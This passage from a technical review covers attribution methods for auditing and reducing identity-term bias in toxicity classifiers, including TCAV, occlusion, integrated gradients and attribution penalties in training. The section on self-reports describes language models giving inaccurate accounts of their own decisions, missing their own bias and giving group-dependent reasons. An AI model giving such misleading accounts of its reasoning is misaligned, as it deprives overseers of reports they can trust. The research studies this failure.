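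To define an idea, they wrote short sentences of the form "They are …" with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They ran the sentences through the network and averaged the internal representations of 50 randomly chosen ones to get a vector *v*, repeating this 100 times for each level. They then took 1,000 random tweets and calculated whether moving each tweet's representation *r* slightly in the direction of *v* would raise the logit ℓ of a given label:

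$$S_v(x) = \nabla \ell(r_x) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV}_v = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_v(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

The score is the share of tweets for which the logit rises. For the label "toxicity", the score averaged 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest, as desired.

The pattern changed when an identity term replaced "They". With neutral adjectives, the classifier was now sensitive for gay people, trans people, Muslims, immigrants and Black people, but not for women or disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the sensitivity stayed high even with very positive adjectives, so "Black people are wonderful" pushes a text towards the toxic label. But for disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives. Averaging over all groups or all contexts would have hidden both results.

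In terms of the two-word example, a positive adjective keeps *h* at 0, so any remaining sensitivity comes from the term's own effect. But TCAV records only whether the logit rises, so an effect of 0.1 would score as high as one of 1.5. TCAV also needs access to the network's internal representations. The comparison between groups uses only one sentence pattern, and Nejadgholi and colleagues leave other ways of expressing sentiment to future work.

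TCAV treats a concept as a fixed direction inside the network. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, drop that assumption. They train a second network *c*(*x*) to recognise concepts such as insult or identity attack, and compare its gradient with that of the toxicity classifier *f*:

$$\text{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla c(x)^{\top} \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla c(x) \rVert^2}.$$

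The result estimates how much the toxicity output changes per unit of change in the concept. To link a concept to a list of words, they average the absolute value of CG over all texts that contain a word from the list. This average also depends on the other words in those texts, so for a list of identity terms it would again mix the effect of the terms with that of their contexts.

### Computing costs

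Wang and colleagues timed the methods on 200 comments about race, processed one at a time on H100 GPUs. They used BERT and Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The table includes DeepLift, which is related to integrated gradients but requires less computation. It passes differences from a baseline back through the network.

| Method | BERT: seconds per text | BERT: memory (GB) | Qwen3-4B: seconds per text | Qwen3-4B: memory (GB) |
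|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 16.6 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.6 | 0.237 | 19.6 |
| Input times gradient | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.236 | 19.6 |
| DeepLift | 0.027 | 0.7 | 0.323 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 | 1.784 | 101.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 | 1.374 | 20.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 | 4.204 | 15.6 |

At these speeds, scoring 100,000 comments with Qwen3-4B would take nearly seven hours with gradients and almost five days with occlusion. Integrated gradients is faster than occlusion but needs so much memory that Wang and colleagues had to use two processors for it.

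Measuring reliance on identity terms takes less computation than the occlusion figures suggest. Occlusion is slow because it masks every word of the text in turn, but this measure needs only the identity terms masked. A comment with one such term takes two runs of the classifier, one with the term and one without. SOC with 20 samples takes 40 runs for the same term, plus the sampling of the contexts. Necessity and sufficiency scores need about 100 altered texts for each word, and a language model to write them. FPP can be used instead to follow a classifier through training, and it takes much less computation because it needs only the classifier's ordinary decisions and the correct labels.

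The extra computing time matters more when training itself uses the scores, because the program then has to recompute them for every batch of texts. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, one pass through the Gab data took about 5 minutes for plain BERT, 12.6 minutes with occlusion and 19.6 minutes with SOC, even with the smaller setting of 5 samples. The *Reproducibility Report* used an older processor and found smaller relative differences, with times of 15.2, 21.1 and 24.6 minutes respectively. In the original experiment, SOC increased memory use by only about 7%.

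## Does a high attribution score mean that a prediction is biased?

A high attribution score on an identity term shows that the term contributed to the classifier's output, but the prediction may still be fair. "I hate Muslims" is hate speech partly because of the word "Muslims", so that word should get a high score even when the classifier treats every group alike. Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of whether high scores coincide with unfair predictions in practice.

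### Testing the scores against group swaps

Their comments came from Civil Comments and from Jigsaw, a competition dataset from the same archive. Each comment mentions one group within a category of race (Black or white people), gender (women or men) or religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews). They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on comments labeled for toxicity. They also prompted three larger language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to say whether a comment is toxic, answering only yes or no.

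For every prediction, they computed a reliance score with each attribution method. They also computed the individual unfairness, which is the change in probability when the group mentioned in the text is replaced with another. The fairness correlation is the Pearson correlation between these two numbers. They calculated it separately for each combination of group and predicted class, such as comments about Black people classified as non-toxic, and averaged the absolute values. Without this separation, a difference between the groups could produce a correlation by itself.

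They tested 16 variants of 11 methods. The table gives most of the results for race on Civil Comments. The gradient-based methods produce a value for each dimension of a word's embedding. The signed score is the mean of these values, and the unsigned score is their L2 norm.

| Method | BERT, signed | BERT, unsigned | Qwen3-4B, signed | Qwen3-4B, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
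| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Input times gradient | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| DeepLift | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Attention | – | 0.62 | – | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.59 | – | 0.02 |
| Attention flow | – | 0.47 | – | 0.04 |

DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers of BERT, reached 0.40. Progressive Inference, which compares a language model's predictions at successive points in the text, reached 0.025 on Qwen3-4B. Because the average uses absolute values, even uninformative scores average above zero. Random numbers would give about 0.025 if the 4,000 comments in the race test split evenly over the four combinations, so several methods detect nothing on Qwen3-4B.

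A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, and the correlation of 0.32 on Qwen3-4B accounts for about 10%. Even so, the scores on Qwen3-4B are useful. When Wang and colleagues split the model's predictions at the median gradient L2 score, individual unfairness averaged 5.02 in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half, on a scale from 0 to 100. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a swap would change little, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would change a lot.

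Part of this relationship may come from differences in the classifier's confidence between comments, unrelated to identity terms. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so when a classifier is very confident, both a swap and a small change to any word's embedding tend to have little effect. This would lower individual unfairness and gradient scores together. It could also explain why raw scores worked better than scores divided by the total for the text, because dividing would remove much of the shared variation. A control that scored a randomly chosen other word in each comment would show how much of the correlation comes from confidence.

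Occlusion and the L2 scores also did best on the other models, on classifiers after debiasing, and in sentiment analysis of 1,000 tweets about men and women. Correlations were low for classifiers trained on copies of texts with the groups swapped, but these classifiers had little unfairness left to detect. Scoring only "he", "she" and three related pronouns worked almost as well as scoring the full list of 222 words per gender.

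Swapping one identity term for another measures individual unfairness directly and takes two runs of the classifier, as many as occlusion. Attribution therefore saves no computation. Its advantage is that it needs no substitute term, so it also applies to sentences that would make no sense about another group.

### Why unsigned scores do better

Individual unfairness measures how much a prediction changes when the group is swapped, regardless of direction, so signed attribution scores can fail to correlate with it. Suppose the identity terms in three comments score 2, −2 and 0, and swapping the groups changes the predicted probabilities by 0.3, 0.3 and 0. These changes have a correlation of 0 with the signed scores but 1 with their absolute values.

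Wang and colleagues similarly say that the mean-based scores are weak because they have to get the direction of each word's contribution right. But direction can't be the whole explanation. Taking absolute values, which removes direction, improved occlusion only from 0.62 to 0.66 on BERT and did not help on Qwen3-4B, while the gradient improved from 0.06 to 0.50 when the L2 norm replaced the mean.

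The gradient probably does poorly mostly because it is averaged over dimensions. Its mean estimates how the model's output would change if every number in the word's embedding rose by the same small amount. Such a uniform rise has no particular meaning, and positive and negative slopes largely cancel. On BERT, the signed correlations rise as the method comes closer to measuring the effect of removing the word: 0.06 for the gradient, 0.30 for input times gradient, 0.45 for integrated gradients and 0.62 for occlusion. Qwen3-4B doesn't follow this order, since integrated gradients falls to 0.04.

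### Faithfulness and the detection of bias

An attribution method is faithful if its scores reflect what the classifier actually used. If the most faithful method were also the best detector of bias, developers could choose a method with standard faithfulness tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether this holds, using two such tests. For comprehensiveness, they masked the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. For sufficiency, they kept only the highest-scoring words and measured the fall again. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Balkır and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different quantity, defined for a single word.) The results for race on BERT include the following.

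| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.45 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 7.44 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Gradient, L2 | 4.82 | 2.99 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, absolute | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

DecompX is the most faithful method by both measures but only middling at detecting bias. Absolute occlusion is the best at detecting bias, though its comprehensiveness is almost the lowest. The correlation between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation is about 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With only 15 variants tested on each model, neither value differs reliably from zero.

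The sign of the scores explains some of the mismatch on BERT. Comprehensiveness is higher when a method finds words whose removal lowers the predicted probability. Absolute occlusion also gives high ranks to words whose removal raises it, and when both kinds are removed together, their effects cancel. Individual unfairness counts changes in either direction, so absolute scores are not at a disadvantage on that measure. On Qwen3-4B, however, the absolute version had the higher comprehensiveness, 22.48 against 20.05.

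Wang and colleagues point to two other differences. The faithfulness tests evaluate the scores of all the words in a text, while the fairness correlation uses only those of identity terms. The tests also mask words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by swapping one group for another. If the term in the text adds *a* to the logit compared with a masked word, and the substitute would add *b*, then masking measures *a* and swapping measures the size of *a* − *b*.

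| Effect of the term, *a* | Effect of the substitute, *b* | Change from masking | Change from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, the classifier relies heavily on both terms but treats the groups alike. In the bottom row, the term has no effect, so even a perfectly faithful method scores it at zero. The classifier would still treat the same comment differently if it named the other group. An audit that looks only for high scores will miss such cases, which are likely to occur in comments about groups that the classifier favours.

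Explanations that look sensible to people are not a reliable guide to fairness either. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained classifiers on biographies and human rights cases, using some methods meant to reduce bias and others meant to make explanations match the words people marked as relevant. They found that fairness and explainability were unrelated.

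### How far the methods disagree

Attribution methods can give different scores to the same words in the same classifier, so the choice of method matters. On the same BERT predictions, KernelSHAP reached a fairness correlation of 0.21 and occlusion reached 0.62. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared Shapley values with integrated gradients on a RoBERTa toxicity classifier trained on 20,000 Civil Comments. The classifier labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. They report that the Shapley scores were concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults, while the integrated gradients scores were spread over many words. In false positives, the Shapley scores were sometimes concentrated on a single swear word or political term.

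This comparison is limited evidence because Dhara and Sheth selected individual cases and did not measure how concentrated the scores were over the whole test set. Their Shapley examples are a toxic comment and a false positive. Their numerical example for integrated gradients is a harmless comment, in which "away", "war" and "to" had the highest scores. A harmless comment usually has no single word that makes it harmless, so any method might spread its scores over many words in such a comment. Dhara and Sheth also did not measure scores on identity terms separately.

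Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for disagreement in data where no word should matter. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, on this data ten times each and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. The classifiers performed at chance because the labels were random. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should rank each position highest equally often.

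None of the methods spread attribution perfectly evenly. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method was from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For BERT on the mixtures of full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 for integrated gradients. Some methods also preferred particular tokens. On sequences of distinct punctuation marks, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.34 for BERT and 0.56 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.07 and 0.18 for integrated gradients. A network trained on random labels could respond more to some positions than to others, but that can't explain why methods applied to the same network disagree.

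The method that differed most from the others also had the least even spread over positions in all six combinations of model and dataset. The same was true of preferences between tokens in four of the six. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem. They were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens barely changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing.

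Kamp and colleagues then trained the models on a real task, detecting causal statements. Each text contained three sentences, which they presented in all six orders. Both models were almost always right, and the position preferences were generally smaller, although BERT's scores were still slightly higher in the last sentence. In texts without a causal statement, the methods more often selected function words and punctuation. Because of the position preferences, small differences between identity terms are hard to interpret if the terms tend to appear in different places, such as "Muslims" at the start of a comment and "Christian" near the end. Placing both terms in the same sentence templates removes this problem.

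### When an identity term is legitimate evidence

Even if attribution measured reliance on identity terms perfectly, a high score would not necessarily mean that a prediction is biased. The definition of hate speech includes its target, so a classifier that ignored identity terms could not do the task. The United Nations definition, which Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Explain the Flag*, covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are". One of their examples is a demand to jail a man because he is a Muslim and therefore, according to the speaker, a terrorist. Without the reference to his religion, the sentence would be an accusation against one person. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) likewise describes the contribution of group names to hate speech as definitional.

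An identity term can also change how a classifier should treat the other words. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups perform poorly on hate against others. Hateful language often refers to stereotypes about a particular group or to its history, so a phrase that is hostile towards Jews may mean little in a sentence about women. A classifier that accounts for this will rely on the identity term for good reason.

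The reply to this objection is that relying on an identity term is a problem only when the classifier does so regardless of context. Balkır and colleagues draw this distinction using necessity and sufficiency. A high score for the identity term may be legitimate in "I hate Muslims", but not in "My neighbour is Muslim".

Swapping one group's name for another answers part of the objection, because legitimate reliance should be about equal for all protected groups. In the two-word classifier, the logit rises by 3.5 when an identity term joins a hostile word. If every group's name has this effect, occlusion gives a score of 3.5 in the hateful sentence, but a swap changes nothing. The objection still applies to sentences whose meaning depends on the group. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* calls these cases asymmetric and discards them, identifying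 them by a language model's estimate of how likely the sentence is with each group's name. Wang and colleagues removed slurs and insulting references from their data, but a sentence can rely on a stereotype about one group without containing either. Some of the individual unfairness in their experiment may therefore be a justified difference in meaning.

The objection is also weaker for toxicity, the label in Civil Comments, because an insult is toxic whether or not it names a group. Identity terms can help a classifier detect toxicity, because attacks on groups are one form of it, but the classifier can detect much of the rest without them.

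Part of the disagreement is about what "biased" means. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome fairness, which concerns how a system's decisions affect different groups, from procedural fairness, which concerns how the system reaches those decisions. Most fairness metrics measure outcomes, while attribution describes the procedure. Someone who cares about procedure can therefore object to a high score on a harmless sentence even if the classifier treats all groups equally. Someone who cares about outcomes can use the score only as a clue to where the classifier might treat groups unequally.

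The same review warns that, without a better definition of procedural fairness, researchers usually just check whether a model uses words tied to protected groups. This check favours a "colourblind" model, whose predictions don't depend on the identity terms in its input. In hate speech detection, such a model would miss the target of the attack.

### What people can learn from the scores

Attribution scores describe one prediction at a time, so someone has to choose which predictions to examine and judge the scores. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods* gives this as one reason such methods have done little to uncover unknown biases, since an auditor must already suspect a problem to pick the right examples. The paper's search of the main archive of language-processing papers found only a handful that used explanations to investigate social bias, and most of these showed just a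 few examples.

People may also fail to recognise a bias when they see it. Suppose a classifier is unfair to speakers of African American English mainly because it flags reclaimed slurs. An auditor who sees a high score on a slur may think the slur is a good reason for the decision.

Wang and colleagues tested human judgment on 48 comments about race, 24 with predictions from BERT and 24 from Qwen3-4B. Annotators read a comment and decided whether it was toxic. They then saw scores from either three signed or three unsigned methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how understandable each explanation was and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. In this test, the fairness correlation is between the bias ratings and individual unfairness.

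| Method | Type | Fairness correlation | Interpretability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | Unsigned | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | Unsigned | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | Unsigned | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Occlusion | Signed | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | Signed | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, mean | Signed | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the L2 version of input times gradient easiest to understand, but their bias ratings based on it barely correlated with individual unfairness. They rated attention the hardest to understand, yet their bias ratings based on it had nearly the highest correlation with individual unfairness. Four of the six annotators said the unsigned scores were more helpful because they contained less noise.

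These figures are very uncertain. If each of the 48 comments counts once, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, and most of the differences between methods could be chance. The annotators also didn't rate bias before seeing the scores, so the study can't show that the scores improved on reading the comment and the prediction alone. The description of the sample is also inconsistent, because Wang and colleagues describe all 48 predictions as correct but report separate results for "correct predictions only", with 0.57 for attention instead of 0.40.

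### A language model's own account

A language model can also explain its decision in words, and these explanations are easier to obtain and read than attribution scores. Wang and colleagues compared such self-reports with attribution on the race comments that Qwen3-4B had classified. In one version, they asked the model whether stereotypes or biases related to race had influenced its answer. In another, they asked it to list the 5 or 10 words that had influenced the answer most, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity term. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, to make the same judgments about Qwen3-4B's predictions. If the judgments are good, the predictions that a method flags as biased should have higher individual unfairness than the rest.

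| Judge | Method | Flagged as biased | Unfairness, flagged | Unfairness, others | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 words | 2,176 | 2.93 | 1.56 | 0.070 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |
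| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 words | 2,729 | 2.88 | 1.74 | 0.063 |
| None | Top half by gradient L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B reported bias in only 86 of 4,000 cases, and these were fairer than the rest. Its word lists did better, but the gradient score separated fair from unfair predictions much more clearly while flagging a similar number. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399 predictions when asked directly, but these were less unfair on average than the 2,000 flagged by the gradient score. The comparison with the direct question is not entirely fair, because the question asks about stereotypes and a prediction can change under a swap for other reasons. The word lists avoid this problem and still do worse than the gradient score. Both judges are also much less capable than current models.

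Wang and colleagues left out newer models that reason in text before answering, because attribution for these models falls mostly on the reasoning steps instead of the comment. An identity term could shape the reasoning and still receive a low score for the final answer.

A model's self-report can include a stated criterion for its decision, which a word score lacks. Wang and Song used self-reports in their audit of four prompted models, which missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups. For each missed statement, they compared the model's written reason with its reasons for flagging the same sentence about other groups. Hy4 Preview, the model with the largest gap, flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as an attack on a group, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. This contrast appeared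 in 22 of the 30 sentence templates where Hy4 Preview missed the version about women, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek Flash.

Among the three models that missed more than a couple of hateful statements about women, 56% to 73% of the reasons for passing them denied that the statement targeted a group or treated it as personal. When the models correctly flagged the same sentences about other groups, at most 7% of the reasons did so. These percentages overstate the evidence that the models apply a special standard to women, because they compare reasons for passing a text with reasons for flagging one, and a model that has just called a sentence non-hateful has to give some reason of this kind. Missed statements about immigrants are a better comparison. Hy4 gave a different reason for passing those, treating the hostility as political opinion.

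Wang and Song treat the written reasons as the criteria a model states, not as evidence of what caused the decision. One of their experiments partly tests whether the two are linked. They added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigration status. If the models missed statements about women because they did not count women as a protected group, the definition should have helped. But Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. With the definition, Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had previously caught, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. This reason matches a change that the experimenters caused, which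 makes it more credible than a reason given after a single decision.

Adding definitions to a prompt can also change a model's stated reasons more than its decisions. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked language models whether 300 posts used a slur in a hostile or a reclaimed sense. When they added definitions to the prompt, words from the definitions spread through the explanations. "Reclamatory", which occurred only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations for the hostile label. Some models' decisions moved closer to those of community members, while others' moved further away. Different models often disagreed about the label but gave very similar explanations, which averaged above 0.9 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. BERTScore tends to be high for any two short texts on the same subject, so this is weak evidence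 by itself. The posts also concern slurs, where the right answer depends on who is speaking, and models may explain their treatment of ordinary identity terms more accurately.

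## How can training penalise attribution to identity terms?

Attribution scores can show that a classifier relies on identity terms, but they don't change the classifier. To reduce the reliance, a developer can add the scores to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2.$$

Here *L*_task is the ordinary classification error, *x* is the text, *S* is a list of identity terms, φ(*w*) is the attribution score of a listed word and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty squares each score, so positive and negative scores of the same size add equally to it, and it also acts on terms that make a text look less toxic. A score of 2 adds four times as much as a score of 1.

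### One training step

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of texts.

1. The program runs the classifier on the batch and computes the task loss from the outputs and the labels.
2. It looks for listed words in each text. A text without any adds nothing to the penalty.
3. It computes the attribution score of each listed word. For occlusion, it runs the classifier again with the word masked.
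4. It squares the scores, adds them up, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to the task loss.
5. It calculates how the total would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The two-word classifier from earlier, *s* = −2 + 1.5*g* + 1*h* + 2*gh*, can illustrate one training step. The identity term adds 1.5 to *s* on its own and another 2 when the hostile word is also present. Suppose the penalty uses occlusion on the logit, λ is 0.1, and each weight moves by 0.1 times the slope of the loss.

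In a hateful text with both words, the identity term scores 3.5. The slope of the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.7 for both the own effect and the interaction. The slope of the task loss is only −0.08, because the classifier already gives this text a probability of 0.92. The step therefore lowers the own effect to 1.44 and the interaction to 1.94. In the harmless text "My neighbour is Muslim", the term scores 1.5. The penalty has a slope of 0.3 and the task loss has a slope of 0.38, so together they lower the own effect to 1.43. The interaction doesn't change because the hostile word is absent.

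On hateful texts, an occlusion penalty therefore removes the useful interaction as fast as the unfair effect. A developer could avoid this by using the training labels to penalise only the harmless texts, but the main experiments penalised every text.

### Gradients of gradients

To reduce a squared score, the program needs to know how the score changes with each weight θ:

$$\frac{\partial \phi^2}{\partial \theta} = 2\phi \, \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}.$$

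An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so its derivative is the difference between two ordinary gradients. Gradient-based scores are harder to penalise because they are already derivatives. If φ = ∂*s*/∂*xᵢ*, training requires ∂²*s*/∂θ∂*xᵢ*, the gradient of a gradient. The program has to calculate the first gradient, record that calculation, and then differentiate through it. Integrated gradients repeats this at every point on the path from the baseline to the text.

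Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, point out that penalising gradients requires every part of the network to be twice differentiable, and that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed. They instead penalise scores calculated in the forward pass, while the network computes its output. These requirements still limit experiments. Wang and colleagues, who use the same objective, penalised integrated gradients only for race on BERT, and left out KernelSHAP, DeepLift and DecompX because they are hard to differentiate.

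### Where the idea comes from

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed training a network to be right for reasons that an expert would accept. The expert marks the features that should not matter in each example, and the loss adds the squared gradients on those features:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2.$$

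*A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if feature *d* of example *n* should not matter and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. The expert doesn't have to mark every example. Ross and colleagues credit a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun with showing that penalising the gradients of all features can improve generalisation. Their contribution was to penalise selected features.

In one of their tests, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the usual way classified only 55% of the test images correctly, against 96% for a network trained and tested on images without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares made the network use the digits instead.

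Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging those on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. They use a soft penalty instead of deleting the features marked as irrelevant, because the marks may be wrong. Both reasons also matter for identity terms. In particular, marking every term on a list of identity terms as irrelevant is wrong whenever a term is legitimate evidence of hate speech.

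Whether a penalty works can depend on the attribution method. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to recognise skin cancer from photographs. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches, and none of the malignant ones did. Penalising attribution to the patches with their own method raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.60, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered it to 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). Because of memory limits, Rieger and colleagues had to run the gradient penalty with small batches and a low learning rate, which may explain part of its poor result.

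### Integrated gradients on Wikipedia comments

Liu and Avci brought the penalty to toxicity classification. They used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of two, three or four words, and trained it on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Their objective gives each word a target score *tᵢ*:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2.$$

Here *aᵢ* is the integrated gradients score of word *i* for the probability of toxicity. The target is zero for identity terms and the current score for every other word, so the other words add nothing to the loss. The same objective can also raise scores. Setting the target to 1 for known insults made a classifier trained on 1% or 5% of the data much more accurate, though the benefit shrank as the data grew.

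They tried values of λ up to 10⁸ and chose 10⁶, which gave the best F1 on validation comments. At this strength, a score of 0.001 on an identity term adds 1 to the loss, which is more than the task loss of 0.69 when a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. The penalty is therefore close to a rule that identity terms must score zero.

Liu and Avci hold the word embeddings constant when they differentiate the penalty, treating the points on the path from the baseline to the text as fixed numbers. They say that differentiating through these points would break the axioms of integrated gradients, and that the second derivatives for the embeddings are slow to compute. The penalty therefore acts directly only on the layers above the embeddings. The embeddings still change, because the task loss adapts them to the new layers. The embeddings nearest to "gay" were insults and swear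 words before the penalty was added, but afterwards the nearest was the padding token, which carries no meaning.

The mean attribution score of "gay" on the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000, and that of "homosexual" from 0.085 to 0.000. The table compares the penalty with two alternatives. One multiplies the task loss by 10 for comments that contain identity terms, and the other replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The equality differences come from template sentences. The last two columns give errors as a share of the real test comments that contain identity terms, so the false positive column is the FPP for the whole list.

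| Training | Accuracy | F1 | FPED | FNED | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.955 | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Tenfold weight | 0.957 | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Placeholder | 0.939 | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Attribution penalty | 0.958 | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Penalty in fine-tuning only | 0.955 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

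The penalty almost eliminated the differences between identity terms on the templates without lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose from 0.955 to 0.958, which means about 96 more of the 31,866 test comments were classified correctly, but with only five training runs this could be chance.

The improvement on real comments was much smaller. FPP fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, while false negatives stayed about the same. The original classifier rarely flagged harmless comments that contained identity terms, probably because most comments are much longer than the templates, so one word matters less. The fall in FPED from 2.77 to 0.01 is therefore good evidence that the penalty changes how the classifier treats short sentences like "I am gay", but it overstates the benefit for ordinary users.

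It is doubtful that the placeholder is as much worse than the penalty as these results suggest, because replacing identity terms should barely affect comments that contain none. Yet the error rate rose by 1.6 percentage points over all comments, nearly as much as the 2.1 points over comments with identity terms. Unless most comments contain an identity term, something other than the placeholder probably made this classifier worse.

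In the fine-tuning variant, Liu and Avci trained a normally trained classifier for two more epochs (passes through the data) with the penalty. This removed the false positive differences on the templates. But the classifier missed more abuse in comments with identity terms than the one trained with the penalty from the start, and F1 on those comments fell from 0.692 to 0.660.

Training took 1 minute without the penalty and 30 minutes with it. Reducing the number of integration steps from 50 to 10 cut the time to 6 minutes, so training time was roughly proportional to the number of steps. Thirty minutes is short, but a 30-fold increase would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

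### SOC and occlusion penalties on BERT

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* replaced integrated gradients with SOC and plain occlusion, which avoid computing gradients of gradients. Even with the SOC penalty, training took less than four times as long as ordinary training. The paper fine-tuned BERT on Gab posts, penalising attribution to 25 identity terms, and on Stormfront sentences, using only the 10 of these terms that also strongly predicted hate there. It tested SOC at strengths of 0.1 and 1.0 and occlusion at 0.1. The scores are differences in logits, so at a strength of 0.1, a score of 1 adds 0.1 to the loss. This penalty is far weaker than Liu and Avci's.

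To measure false positives, they collected *New York Times* articles containing the listed terms, 12,500 for the Gab list and 5,000 for the Stormfront list. They assumed these articles contain no hate speech except in quotations, so accuracy on them is one minus the false positive rate. Plain BERT flagged as hate speech a passage saying that for many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is "black against black". The results are percentages averaged over ten training runs.

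| Method | Gab precision | Gab recall | Gab F1 | News accuracy (Gab) | Stormfront F1 | News accuracy (Stormfront) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Word removal | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion, 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC, 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
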